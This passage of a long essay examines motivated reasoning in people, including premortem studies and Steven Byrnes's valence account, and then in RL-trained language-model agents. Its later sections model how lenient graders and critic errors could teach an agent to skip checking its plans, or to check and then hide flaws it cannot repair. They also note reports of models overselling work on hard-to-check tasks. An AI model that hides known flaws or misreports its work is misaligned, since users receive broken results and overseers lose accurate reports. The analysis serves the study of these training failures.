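Researchers have tried to connect pruning to mood. One hypothesis is that low levels of serotonin, a chemical messenger in the brain, weaken the reflex that cuts off bad branches, which might leave depressed people pruning too little. However, Huys and colleagues found that pruning was stronger in participants with more symptoms of low mood, none of whom counted as clinically depressed. *A comparison of 'pruning' during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* included patients but did not measure brain chemistry, so it could not test the serotonin hypothesis directly.

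### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the premortem to get teams to look for flaws before a project starts. The leader explains the plan and then announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason each, starting with the project manager, until they have listed them all. Afterwards the manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan.

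*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) presents the method mainly as a way to get people to voice their doubts during planning. Klein argues that many projects fail because people are reluctant to do so. McDermott (2023) describes keeping quiet himself at a class that Klein taught. Klein showed the participants the agenda and asked for comments, and nobody spoke, although McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events. In one of Klein's examples, a team was writing software for planners of air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the program would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The developers already knew of a shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it.

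In both cases somebody had already seen the flaw. A premortem may therefore uncover many problems without changing how anyone thinks, just by making criticism the task instead of a sign of disloyalty. Tests in which people work alone, or in which an outsider judges the quality of what they find, are more useful for learning whether people avoid thinking about failure.

Advocates of the premortem often cite a figure of 30%. Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and cites a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. The experiment compared people who explained an event as if it had certainly happened with people who explained one that might happen. The first group gave about 30% more reasons. *The premortem*, an online review of the evidence, points out that the experimenters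 did not assess whether the reasons were any good, so the extra ones may not have included any real dangers.

Later experiments mostly measured confidence. *The premortem* also summarises a 2010 study by Veinott, Klein and Wiggins in which 178 students assessed a university's plan for a flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or its cons alone. In *Premortem*, Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) gave 53 students a plan for responding to a security breach. Those who imagined its failure lost more confidence than those who imagined its success or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals lost about the same amount of confidence, which suggests that the exercise does more than free people to speak in front of colleagues.

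Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were already too confident, and neither experiment compared the ratings with how the plans turned out. The students Buehler and colleagues tested became less optimistic but no more accurate.

Gallop and colleagues (2016) came closer to measuring the quality of the search. They trained 101 experienced programme managers and engineers in either premortems or ordinary brainstorming, then gave teams of four to six people 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo. A panel scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which method each team had used. *The premortem* reports that the premortem teams found more risks that scored well on both. They were also better at spotting the rare, serious problems that planners had missed in the real case behind the exercise. This is the best of these results, but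 it rests on only about twenty teams and one scenario. EFCOG, a group of contractors at US government energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems from nearly eight years of projects at the Savannah River nuclear site and judged the technique very efficient at revealing risks, but its assessors already favoured the method.

Finding reasons for failure does not guarantee that people will act on them. Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four experiments with 2,345 people in total, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But participants tended to blame their imagined failures on bad luck, the weather and other things outside their control, much as Buehler's students had explained their past lateness. That may be fair for a basketball prediction, but it is harder to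 defend for a health goal. Those who had done a premortem were also no more likely to take opportunities to improve their results, for example by doing more research or revising a prediction.

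## How a value signal that steers thought could bias belief

People rarely think about failure unless something prompts them to, such as a premortem exercise. In December 2023 Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain partly to predict how advanced AI might behave, proposed a mechanism that could explain why. In his account, the brain keeps or drops each thought according to how appealing it is, and biased beliefs are a side effect. He expects capable AI systems to share this weakness, though he thinks it may not matter much.

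### How desires get around the evidence

In *Valence & Beliefs*, Byrnes points out that wishful thinking has limits. For example, people don't spend the day opening an empty wallet in the hope of finding cash. He attributes this to the brain learning beliefs from prediction errors. When people see something unexpected, the brain adjusts its model of the world to predict better next time, whether or not they like what they saw. Reward trains a different part of the system, which chooses what to do.

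Wanting something to be true therefore can't directly make a person believe it. But desires influence what people read, whom they talk to and what they attend to, and these choices determine what data the brain learns from. Byrnes calls this a loophole. In his example, someone who wants to believe that socialists tend to be violent can search the internet for stories about violent socialists, read the top 50, and avoid thinking about how one-sided this is. They then come to sincerely believe it through ordinary learning from those stories.

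People tend to choose information that agrees with their views. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (Seth Herd, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Hart and colleagues (2009) of studies in which people picked what to read, usually from a list of titles. The odds of picking something that agreed with their views were almost twice the odds of picking something that didn't (an odds ratio of 1.92). But people may also expect sources that agree with them to be more accurate, so this figure doesn't isolate the effect of what they want to be true.

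### Opening a coconut and finding a flaw

The loophole also applies to evidence that people generate by thinking. Byrnes's *Introduction* to his series describes valence as a signal that responds to each thought. A thought with positive valence stays and may lead to an action or another thought, while the brain drops a thought with negative valence and picks a replacement partly at random. Valence is different from pleasure. Someone who is cold may not enjoy walking upstairs but goes anyway because the thought "I'm getting a sweater" has positive valence.

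In *Valence & Normativity*, Byrnes adds the simplifying assumption that thoughts are made of pieces, and that a thought's valence is roughly a weighted sum of the valences of its pieces.

Someone who wants to open a coconut but doesn't know how might keep the ending "and then the coconut is open" in mind and try out different beginnings. Someone checking a widget design for flaws does something similar with the ending "and then the widget fails", which would mean embarrassment and a lot of extra work. The numbers below are invented and give each piece equal weight.

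| Thought | Valence of beginning | Valence of ending | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I hit the coconut with a rock, and then it opens | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| I bite the coconut, and then it opens | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| The hinge rusts, and then the widget fails | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| The battery has a subtle and interesting fault, and then the widget fails | +2 | −5 | −3 |

A person trying to open a coconut keeps thinking because even a bad idea for opening it has positive valence, while a designer thinking about a widget is inclined to stop if even interesting ideas about it have negative valence.

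The effect on the search can be large. Suppose the widget has one serious flaw, and each thought has a 10% chance of finding it. If the designer has a 50% chance of giving up after each unsuccessful thought, they will find the flaw only 18% of the time. If the search were pleasant and the chance of giving up were 5%, they would find it 69% of the time.

Stopping early does not by itself make the designer overconfident. If they initially thought a serious flaw was 50% likely, and knew that their search had only an 18% chance of finding one if it existed, they should still put the probability at 45% after finding nothing. If they mistake the short search for the longer one, they will be overconfident and put it at 24%. Byrnes's account can explain this mistake too, because "I hardly looked" is another unwelcome thought. In the example about socialists, the person likewise had to avoid noticing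 how selectively they had read.

Organisations sometimes assign the search for a plan's flaws to a red team, a separate group whose job is to make the plan fail. In Byrnes's terms, these people want the plan to fail, and that desire sustains their search. He also warns that what people want may differ from their official goal. For example, a small child told to pick up a bowl without help may pretend they can't, because failing would prove that the request was unreasonable.

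The sum-of-parts assumption has exceptions. People can enjoy imagining the defeat of someone they hate, even though the thought includes that person. Byrnes rewrote his discussion of such cases in June 2026 and now applies the assumption to a learned guess about valence that innate drives can override. He also accepts that people can reframe a bad outcome, for example by thinking about winning a war instead of losing it. The widget designer could similarly think "and then I catch the flaw before any customer does", which might keep the search going.

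This flexibility makes the account hard to test. Herd describes an experiment by Taber and Lodge (2006) in which the participants with the strongest beliefs and most knowledge spent 25–50% longer on arguments they disagreed with than on ones they agreed with, and used most of the extra time to criticise them. Byrnes's account can explain this long engagement as well as the avoidance of unwelcome thoughts, because a thought that ends with "and then this argument turns out to be wrong" is welcome. To make a firm prediction, a researcher would need to know in advance which ending a person had in mind.

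### Unpleasant thoughts that stay, and likes that count as evidence

Byrnes uses involuntary attention to explain why the parent keeps imagining disasters after a missed curfew. Valence controls voluntary attention, but other signals can control attention independently of valence. Byrnes thinks an itch, for example, acts on attention through the brainstem. A person with a very itchy arm may drop one unpleasant thought about the itch, but the next thought has to be about the itch too.

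Byrnes suggests that anxiety works in the same way. The parent drops the thought of an injury because it is unpleasant, but anxiety limits the thoughts that can replace it to others that could explain the feeling, such as an arrest. This would explain why worried people think of so many possibilities without welcoming any of them. But Byrnes defines attention as involuntary whenever valence does not control it, so he could classify any exception as involuntary. The explanation needs independent evidence that anxiety affects attention in the way he proposes.

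Valence may also affect belief without controlling attention. Byrnes thinks the brain uses it, alongside features such as appearance and smell, to sort things into categories. Someone who dislikes Ahmed may find it harder to judge him a talented dancer, because "talented" is a favourable category. Using valence this way is sometimes reasonable, since a company that makes great mufflers probably makes good tyres too. But it could slant a person's conclusion even after they have considered all the evidence.

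### What rests on neuroscience

Some parts of this account are better supported than others. A commenter with a background in computational neuroscience says under the LessWrong post *Why Motivated Reasoning?* that researchers have studied how the brain uses reinforcement learning to choose actions fairly thoroughly, and understand the broad outlines. The commenter adds that brain anatomy strongly suggests this system also selects thoughts. Herd agrees that Byrnes's psychological description fits what is known about learning driven by dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward.

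The more specific claims are conjecture. Byrnes presents the existence of a single valence signal, its rough additivity and his explanation of anxious thoughts as his own proposals, and says he leaves out much of the brain's complexity. *Valence & Beliefs* reports no experiment that measured such a signal while people looked for flaws in a plan. Herd endorses the account but now gives more weight than before to other causes of confirmation bias, such as differences in prior beliefs and a tendency to discount evidence from ideological opponents.

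### Reinforcement in the wrong place

Scott Alexander gives a related explanation in *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning*. If someone visits a place full of lions and gets mauled, reinforcement should make them less likely to plan another trip there. But seeing a lion is also unpleasant, so if reinforcement trained the visual system in the same way, people would learn not to recognise lions. Alexander infers that reward trains the brain regions responsible for behaviour in this way, but not those responsible for perception.

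Some behaviours, such as turning to look at a yellowish blob, are meant to find something out. Opening a budgeting program is another, and people who suspect they are behind on their taxes may dread it and put it off while their finances get worse. Alexander speculates that the brain handles unfamiliar subjects such as taxes and politics partly with circuits that learn from reward. If only 5% of the processing worked this way, people could still learn not to check on their taxes, though they could not learn to believe they had already done them.

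Byrnes and Alexander agree that desires can bias what people look at. But Alexander also suggests that reward can influence how far people revise a belief once they have seen the evidence. An experiment could compare the accounts by showing everyone the same evidence and giving them no choice about what to read. If Byrnes's loophole were the main source of bias, the bias should shrink considerably. The test would be imperfect, because people could still choose which parts to dwell on.

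Several readers objected that Alexander had misdescribed reinforcement learning, and he published their comments in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning*. A reader called Fox pointed out that reinforcement learning compares actions given the current situation. Suppose a lion is present. Seeing it loses 10 points because it ruins the day, while failing to see it brings a 50% chance of losing 1,000. Seeing the lion has an expected value of −10 and missing it −500, so people should learn from reward to see lions. Another reader asked how AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, had overcome the fear of checking hidden parts of the map. An agent rewarded for winning has good reason to look for the enemy, even if it would be better off with no enemy there.

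Alexander replied by describing an investor who checks the price of Bitcoin every day but will not sell until retirement. A green arrow feels good and a red one feels bad, and an investor who died before selling would never have suffered any later consequence for seeing the wrong colour. Yet investors don't start to see red arrows as green. He concluded that delayed consequences can't explain why their vision stays accurate, though he allowed that a change large enough to alter how they see the arrow might damage their vision in other ways.

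The objection and the reply are compatible. Fox's argument shows that learning from reward doesn't necessarily favour ignorance, and the Bitcoin example suggests that accurate vision doesn't depend on reward. But people can still remain ignorant when looking is a choice and the harm from not looking comes late or never. Fox explains unopened tax letters by saying that people's dislike of opening them outweighs the expected benefit. They probably also underestimate the chance of bad news, but he treats that as a separate error.

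Another commenter, Gabriel, proposed that thoughts compete for attention according to their probability of being right multiplied by the value of being right. In an invented example, an idea with a 10% chance of being right and a value of 50 scores 5, while one with a 90% chance and a value of 5 scores 4.5, so the less likely idea gets the attention. Gabriel expects value to dominate in abstract matters, where people get little feedback about probabilities.

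### Explanations that need no valence signal

*Why Motivated Reasoning?* challenges the view that people deceive themselves mainly to persuade others. Someone playing the strategy game Civilization at 10 pm may decide that this turn isn't a natural stopping point and that going to bed half an hour late won't matter, even though nobody else is there to persuade. The post suggests that an older, short-term planner in the brain looks for anything that will soon lead to something pleasant, including arguments that satisfy a newer, long-term planner. A commenter objected that gamblers overrate lottery tickets without any obvious short-term reward.

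Byrnes replied that motivated reasoning needs no special evolutionary explanation, much as humans' inability to fly needs none. If the brain searches for appealing thoughts, it will learn that it can avoid an unpleasant possibility by not thinking about it. He regards involuntary attention as a partial workaround for this.

Another explanation starts from the idea that people plan by imagining the outcome they want and inferring what would lead to it. This works as long as they change only their choice of action. But someone who wants to keep playing and also feel rested tomorrow may instead lower their forecast of how tired they will be. The bias would then come from confusing what one can control with what one can only predict. A mind could make this mistake without avoiding any unpleasant thought, so making it easier to think about failure would not fix it.

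A commenter who works in control engineering went further, arguing that any system that acts on the world has to expect success. For example, a good temperature controller keeps adjusting the heat until it predicts the target temperature. Another commenter replied that an agent choosing among actions has to predict different results for different actions, or it couldn't tell good actions from bad ones. That reply seems right for an agent comparing plans, because it has to be able to predict that some will fail.

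### Whether a designer could remove the tendency

Byrnes doubts that anyone could build a capable AI without some of this bias. In a footnote to *Valence & Beliefs*, he argues that an AI that can apply its full intelligence and motivation to managing its own thinking and choosing what to learn from will be at least somewhat susceptible to motivated reasoning, because its desires will influence what it examines. He doubts that an AI without that ability will ever do innovative science at a human level. His examples of AIs without it are GPT-4 and AIXItl, a theoretical agent that searches through programs up to a fixed length and running time.

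The weak point in Byrnes's argument is the claim that any AI able to manage its own thinking will be susceptible to motivated reasoning. An agent could judge a thought by how useful it is to pursue, instead of by how much it likes what the thought is about. Suppose another minute spent looking for flaws lowers the agent's score by 1 point and has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would lower it by 20 points if fixed later. The minute is worth 0.1 × 20 − 1 = +1, so the agent should keep looking, even though "the widget fails" has a valence of −5. Byrnes's argument works only if the −5 affects that decision. This may well happen in people, but it does not follow from the ability to direct one's own thinking.

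A commenter on his post similarly suggested that an AI might be able to evaluate thoughts differently depending on the context. The thought that the widget will fail should count against the plan during planning, but in favour of continuing during a search for faults. Designers could therefore give planning and fault-finding separate evaluators.

Byrnes answered, with low confidence, that this probably wouldn't work. An agent may need to plan and look for faults at the same time, so the two activities may be hard to separate. It also has to decide how much time to spend on each, which requires a common measure of value. He thought that flexible learned habits would handle this better than rules written by a programmer, and that a successful version of the proposal would be almost equivalent to such habits.

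The need for a common measure is not a strong objection, because a company can fund development and testing from one budget and still reward its testers for finding defects. Byrnes's own *Reward Is Not Enough* describes a similar arrangement in songbirds. The part of the brain that controls singing needs more reward when the song sounds better, but the part that decides whether to practise needs more when the song sounds worse. Byrnes says evolution solved this by sending the two parts different signals. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* includes a similar proposal, that evolution gave the brain many specific training signals for different areas.

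Planning and fault-finding use much of the same knowledge, so they may be harder to separate than singing and the decision to practise. But if designers or later learning can correct the bias, the footnote shows at most that capable agents start with it. Byrnes himself expects a sufficiently intelligent AI to learn habits that compensate for it.

### Language models that reason in text

Language models that reason at length before they answer don't fit neatly into either of Byrnes's groups, and he was not considering them. Unlike GPT-4 as he describes it, they can manage their own thinking to some extent, by questioning a step, trying another approach or looking for more information. But they also differ from the kind of agent he describes in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, whose designers write a world model and a value function into the source code as separate structures.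 A language model normally has one network that does both jobs.

| | The brain, in Byrnes's account | A language model trained to reason with RL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What trains beliefs | Prediction errors | Prediction in pretraining, then reward, in the same network |
| What ends a line of thought | Valence, while the person is thinking | Learned tendencies about what to write next |
| What selects the evidence | Attention and action | The model's commands, searches and earlier text |
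| What keeps attention on a danger | Involuntary attention | Nothing built in, though instructions can help |

In RL, the closest counterpart to valence is a critic, but developers who use one normally need it only during training. The finished model writes without a separate signal for discarding unappealing thoughts. If it avoids thinking about failure, it must have learned this during training, from human text or from reward. If such a model did original science, that would therefore count against Byrnes's argument, unless training had given the model its own way of favouring some thoughts for their appeal.

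The attention loophole carries over more directly to AI agents. If a coding agent never runs a failing test on the old version of the program, it will reach its conclusion without knowing whether the test failed there too. Everything it writes may still follow reasonably from the files it opened, much as the belief about socialists followed from the 50 stories.

Language models also lack a protection that Byrnes attributes to the brain, because reward training can change the parts of the network that represent facts. *Reward Is Not Enough* illustrates the danger with Ned, an imaginary man whose whole brain changes after any bad event to make that event less likely. Ned hears a scuttling sound while camping, opens his eyes and sees a spider running towards him. Afterwards he is less keen on camping, but also less likely to open his eyes at such a sound or recognise a spider when he sees one.

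The comparison with Ned exaggerates the risk for language models, for the reason Fox gave about lions. If noticing a bug leads a model to fix it and pass more tests, training will make the model more likely to notice bugs. But if the grader would have accepted the work anyway, looking for bugs earns the model no extra reward.

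## When reward teaches an agent to check its plan and when it teaches it not to

Whether an agent learns to look for flaws in its plan depends on the grader and on how the training algorithm divides credit for a result among the steps that led to it.

An agent has a plan that will work with probability p = 0.5. It can carry out the plan at once or check it first. Checking finds any flaw but reduces the reward by c = 0.05, perhaps because the developers penalize time. The agent repairs a flaw with probability r = 0.6. If it can't, it discloses the flaw and earns nothing for the result. A working result earns 1, and for now the grader catches every flaw.

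An agent that skips the check earns 0.5 on average. An agent that checks delivers a working result 80% of the time, because half of its plans are sound and it repairs 60% of the others. After subtracting the penalty for checking, it earns 0.75 on average. An algorithm that compares the total reward of many attempts will therefore make checking more common, even though half of all checks find a flaw in the plan.

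### Credit for each step

Some algorithms use a critic to assign credit to each step separately. That credit is the reward received at the step plus the critic's new prediction of future reward, minus its old prediction.

Suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0.9 before the agent decides whether to check its plan. After a check, it correctly predicts 1 for a sound plan and 0.6 for a flawed one, or 0.80 on average. The average surprise is 0.80 − 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.15, so training discourages checking. If the agent skips the check, the critic still predicts 0.9, so there is no surprise at that point. When the result arrives, the surprise averages 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, but this penalizes the agent's last step, not its earlier decision to skip.

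If the critic had correctly predicted 0.5 for an agent that normally skips the check, checking would have produced a surprise of +0.25. Checking gains credit whenever the critic's first prediction is below 0.75. An equal error in the predictions before and after the check would cancel out, so the reversal happens only if the critic is too optimistic about unchecked plans in particular.

A critic that is too pessimistic about them has the opposite effect. With a first prediction of 0.3, the surprise is +0.45. One reader quoted in *Highlights From The Comments On Motivated Reasoning And Reinforcement Learning* suggested that evolution gave people this kind of pessimism. If "there might be a lion" is scarier than "there is a lion", looking brings relief. The example doesn't depend on such feelings or on anything like the valence signal in Byrnes's account.

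Most algorithms with a critic also count later surprises. A surprise n steps later counts λⁿ times as much as an immediate one, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, only the immediate surprise counts. At λ = 1, the surprises add up to the total reward minus the first prediction, so the critic only provides a baseline. With a baseline of 0.9, checking scores −0.15 and skipping scores −0.4, so checking keeps its advantage of 0.25.

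Values of λ close to 1 can still cause trouble over long texts. A language model's steps are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose λ is 0.95 and the result of a check arrives immediately. If at least 20 tokens (about one sentence) separate the decision to skip the check from the final result, the later disappointment of −0.4 counts for less than the check's −0.15, and training favours skipping.

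### How outcomes correct the critic

The critic's error should shrink as training moves its predictions toward the rewards that follow. If each skipped check moves the prediction a tenth of the way toward the outcome, the average prediction falls from 0.9 to below 0.75 after five attempts. Checks then start to gain credit, but by that time the agent may have almost stopped checking, and training can only reinforce checks that occur.

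*Linking confidence biases to reinforcement-learning processes* (2023) notes that people remain overconfident in learning tasks even though they see the outcome of every trial.

A critic's errors can change how much a language model reasons. In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common RL algorithm with a critic, to train a model on competition mathematics. The model's answers soon became much shorter and worse. The critic had started as a copy of a model trained to score finished answers, and it gave unfinished ones low scores. Each additional token therefore looked like an improvement, and the earliest tokens received the most undeserved credit.

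To fix this, Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on complete outcomes from a fixed model. They also set λ to 1 when training the critic, because at 0.95 less than 1% of the final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier. They kept λ at 0.95 for the policy. The two changes raised the score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination from 5.6 to 49.0, and *VAPO* (2025) adopted both. Unlike the critic in the example, the one in this experiment was too pessimistic early on, and nobody measured how often the model checked its work. So the experiment shows that critic error can cut reasoning short, but not that it specifically discourages the model from looking for flaws.

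### A grader that misses flaws

If the grader catches an undisclosed flaw only with probability g, skipping the check returns 1 − (1 − p)g, because the agent loses reward only when the plan is flawed and the grader catches it. Checking still returns 0.75, so it returns more than skipping only if g exceeds 1 − r + c/(1 − p), which is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 here.

At g = 0.2, skipping the check returns 0.9. The critic's prediction of 0.9 looked far too high when the grader caught everything, but it now matches the reward, so further outcomes will not lower it, even though only half of the plans work. Comparing whole attempts also favors skipping, because checking returns only 0.75. The user would still be better off with the agent that checks, which delivers working results 80% of the time instead of 50%.

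Even if checking used no resources, it would not raise the agent's expected reward in this example unless g exceeded 0.4, because an agent that finds a flaw it can't repair has to disclose it and so loses a reward it would probably have received without checking. The threshold is lower for an agent that is better at repairing flaws. If the agent could repair 90% of them, checking would raise its expected reward once g exceeded 0.2.

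The requirement to disclose makes a large difference, as a comparison with an agent that hides the flaws it can't repair shows.

| Chance that the grader catches a hidden flaw | Skip the check | Check and disclose | Check and hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

When the grader catches 20% of hidden flaws (g = 0.2), the dishonest agent does slightly better by checking its plan, while the honest one does better by not checking. Training an agent to disclose every flaw it knows about may therefore also teach it not to look for flaws, unless disclosure is rewarded. At this catch rate, the reward for disclosing a flaw would have to exceed 0.75 for the honest agent to do better by checking.

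An agent that skips checks for this reason may still judge its plan correctly and, if asked, give it a 50% chance of working. The reward affects whether the agent looks for evidence, but the agent's belief is biased only if it treats an unchecked plan as if it had passed a check. The critic's 0.9 is a forecast of reward, so it doesn't establish what the agent believes about the plan.

The example ignores that real checks miss some flaws and raise false alarms, and that an agent may be able to tell which plans are doubtful and check only those. It also leaves out ways developers can change the reward. They can penalise hidden flaws. If the grader scored a hidden flaw it caught as −1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. They can also reward accurate statements of confidence. Finally, the example treats each kind of task separately, but a model that learns to check its plans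 on well-graded tasks may also do so on badly graded ones. It could instead learn to check only on well-graded tasks, which would fit reports that models oversell their work mostly on tasks that are hard to check.

### Learning more from good surprises

Outcomes correct the critic only if it learns equally from good and bad ones. Suppose instead that its prediction V changes by a₊ × (R − V) when the reward R is higher than predicted, and by a₋ × (R − V) when it is lower. If the reward is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, V stops drifting when the average upward and downward changes are equal, that is, when a₊p(1 − V) = a₋(1 − p)V. Solving for V gives

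V = a₊p / (a₊p + a₋(1 − p)).

With p = 0.5 and rates of 0.3 and 0.1, V settles around 0.75. This is the rule's equilibrium, so more data will not bring V down to 0.5.

If the critic's predictions after the check are accurate, 0.75 is exactly the prediction at which a check in the checking example brings no surprise on average, and a stronger asymmetry would permanently discourage checking, even with a perfect grader. But if the critic overrates the chance of a repair by the same rule, it predicts 0.82 for a flawed plan instead of 0.6, and the check still brings a surprise of about +0.11. The good rate would then have to be about 12 times the bad one to make checking unattractive, so a moderate asymmetry is probably not enough.

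*Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning* (Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues, 2017) fitted this rule to people's repeated choices between two abstract symbols, each of which paid €0.50 either 25% or 75% of the time. Among 50 people, the average learning rates were 0.36 for good surprises and 0.22 for bad ones. In a second experiment with 35 people, where the bad outcome was a loss of €0.50, the rates were 0.45 and 0.18.

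The averages hide large differences between people. A model with a single learning rate fit 25 of the first 50 participants better. For the other 25, the two rates averaged 0.27 and 0.04, and someone who kept learning at those rates would eventually value a symbol that pays 25% of the time as if it paid 69% of the time.

In *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, participants who also saw what the option they passed over would have paid learned more from good news about the option they chose and from bad news about the other one. This looks more like defending a choice than general optimism, and it fits the finding in *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* that the bias disappears when the experimenter makes the choice. Palminteri and Lebreton (2022), in *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, argue that the asymmetry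 appears across many settings and species and makes learners too optimistic about their rewards.

### Whether the asymmetry is real and useful

The main objection is that a habit of repeating choices produces similar behaviour. Someone who picks the same symbol again after a loss may have given the loss too little weight, or may just tend to repeat themselves. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, used a model that allows for both to analyse data from 143 people in each version of the task. The asymmetry disappeared in these data, but it remained in one of two earlier datasets that they reanalysed.

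That correction isn't fully reliable either. In *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran simulated people who learn equally from good and bad news but tend to repeat choices. Fitting the combined model still produced an asymmetry in nearly all of the ten simulated experiments. Some published findings failed a test designed to allow for this error, but a significant asymmetry remained across the experiments as a whole. In *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning*, Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri (2025) likewise cite a meta-analysis that detected both the asymmetry and the habit of repeating choices.

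Other modelling choices matter too. *Learning From Success or Failure?* found that the asymmetry disappeared when models allowed learning rates to change during the task. According to *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, researchers have not even agreed on its direction. Some people probably learn more from good surprises than from bad ones, but early estimates of the difference were likely too large.

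A biased learner can still make better choices. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022), in *A normative account of confirmation bias during reinforcement learning*, simulated agents that see the outcomes of both options and give more weight to those that confirm their choice. When one option gave a reward 65% of the time and the other 35%, a moderately biased agent overvalued the better one, at about 0.8, and undervalued the worse one. The wider gap helped because the agents chose with some randomness, which leads to the wrong choice less often when the values are further apart. Across a wide range of tasks, the biased agents got 1.6% to 5.5% more reward than agents that averaged past rewards, depending on the amount of randomness. Without randomness, the averaging agents got about 0.2% more.

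A strongly biased agent can get stuck believing that the worse option is better. In the 65% and 35% case, this becomes possible once confirming news has about 1.86 times the weight of disconfirming news, according to the formula that Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz derive for choices without randomness. The benefit of the bias also depends on seeing both outcomes. When agents saw only the outcome of the option they chose, and both options usually paid, giving more weight to good surprises reduced their earnings. An AI agent that skips a check usually sees only the outcome of skipping it, because it never finds out what the check would have shown.

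ENS's *Some cognitive biases would contaminate even our simplest mental mechanisms*, which announces a paper by Palminteri and Lebreton, suggests that adding such biases to AI algorithms could improve them. That may be true for choosing between options, where only the ranking matters. But whether to check a plan also depends on how good the plan is in absolute terms. A bias that raises the plan's estimated value from 0.5 to 0.75 can make the agent decide wrongly about checking, even if it still ranks the options correctly.

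### How developers train language models now

The critics in current language model training don't normally have this asymmetry. Yuan and colleagues, for example, train theirs to minimise the squared difference between prediction and outcome, which penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. Many developers avoid critics altogether. *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and its descendants as the dominant methods. GRPO samples several answers to the same problem and gives every token in an answer the same credit, which is the answer's reward minus the group's average. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* (2026) describes such comparisons as widely adopted for agents that search for information.

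In the checking example with a perfect grader, a large group would average 0.625 if half its attempts included a check. Attempts with a check would receive +0.125 on average, and those without one would receive −0.125. No critic could distort this comparison.

Some versions of GRPO can still reverse the result through a common option, which divides the credit by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose the 50% success rate comes from a mixture of tasks. The agent always gets half of them right at the first attempt and the other half wrong, and it can't tell which are which. On the easy tasks, the reward is 1 without a check and 0.95 with one. The standard deviation is only 0.025, so dividing by it turns this small difference into −1 for checking and +1 for skipping. On the hard tasks, checking receives only about +0.62. The average credit for checking is therefore −0.19, and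 training discourages it. Without the division, checking would receive more credit than skipping. The reversal happens only if checking reduces the reward, for instance through a penalty on long answers.

Giving every token the same credit is also imprecise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a final reward does not show which reasoning step made an attempt succeed. When an agent skips a check and gets lucky, training reinforces everything it wrote, including any sentence that dismissed the check. Over enough attempts, the failures from skipping checks outweigh the lucky successes, but that can take a lot of data.

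Researchers have therefore tried to assign credit to intermediate steps. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 core methods, some of which use a language model as the critic. The system in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a judge model select an important part of an attempt, then estimates its value by running fresh attempts from that point. Applied to the decision to check, this would recover the true averages of 0.75 and 0.5 without a critic's forecast. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts a step's credit according to how improbable the step was for the model. *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models* adds credit for individual searches, scored from the question and the retrieved documents alone. Because the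 scoring leaves out the model's own thoughts, a persuasive but slanted argument can't raise a search's score.

Wen and colleagues relied most heavily on a critic. They trained a small model to write mathematical proofs. On some problems, they stopped it after 10,000 tokens and used the critic's prediction instead of a final score. They believe this is the first use of λ = 0 in this kind of language model training. The best score on a set of olympiad problems was 20.57%, compared with 18.50% for GRPO.

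Their method relies on the critic for a problem only after the critic's recent predictions on that problem have proved accurate. Without this safeguard, one version's score fell from 13.56% to 13.10% over ten training steps, whereas it reached 15.33% with the safeguard. Even on problems where the method relied on the critic, the critic's predictions from partway through a proof missed the average result by 0.21. In the checking example, an error of just over 0.25 is enough to make training discourage checking.

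Comparing predictions with actual scores protects against an inaccurate critic but not against a lenient grader. During training, the model that graded the proofs had neither a reference solution nor a marking scheme, although it had both for the final evaluation. If it tended to miss a certain kind of gap in a proof, a critic could pass the accuracy test by predicting that the grader would miss it. Fresh attempts from an intermediate step have the same limitation, because the same grader scores them. Current methods mostly rely on final rewards, so the grader is more likely than an over-optimistic critic to make a model stop checking.

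### Habits copied from human text

Even before it receives any reward, a language model may also have learned from its pretraining text to avoid checking its plans. That text contains people's excuses, but also code reviews, accident reports and corrected proofs, so the model can learn to look for flaws as well as to explain them away.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, so an inherited habit can survive RL without contributing to the reward. If an agent tends to write "this failure looks unrelated" in attempts that succeed for other reasons, training will reinforce that sentence too.

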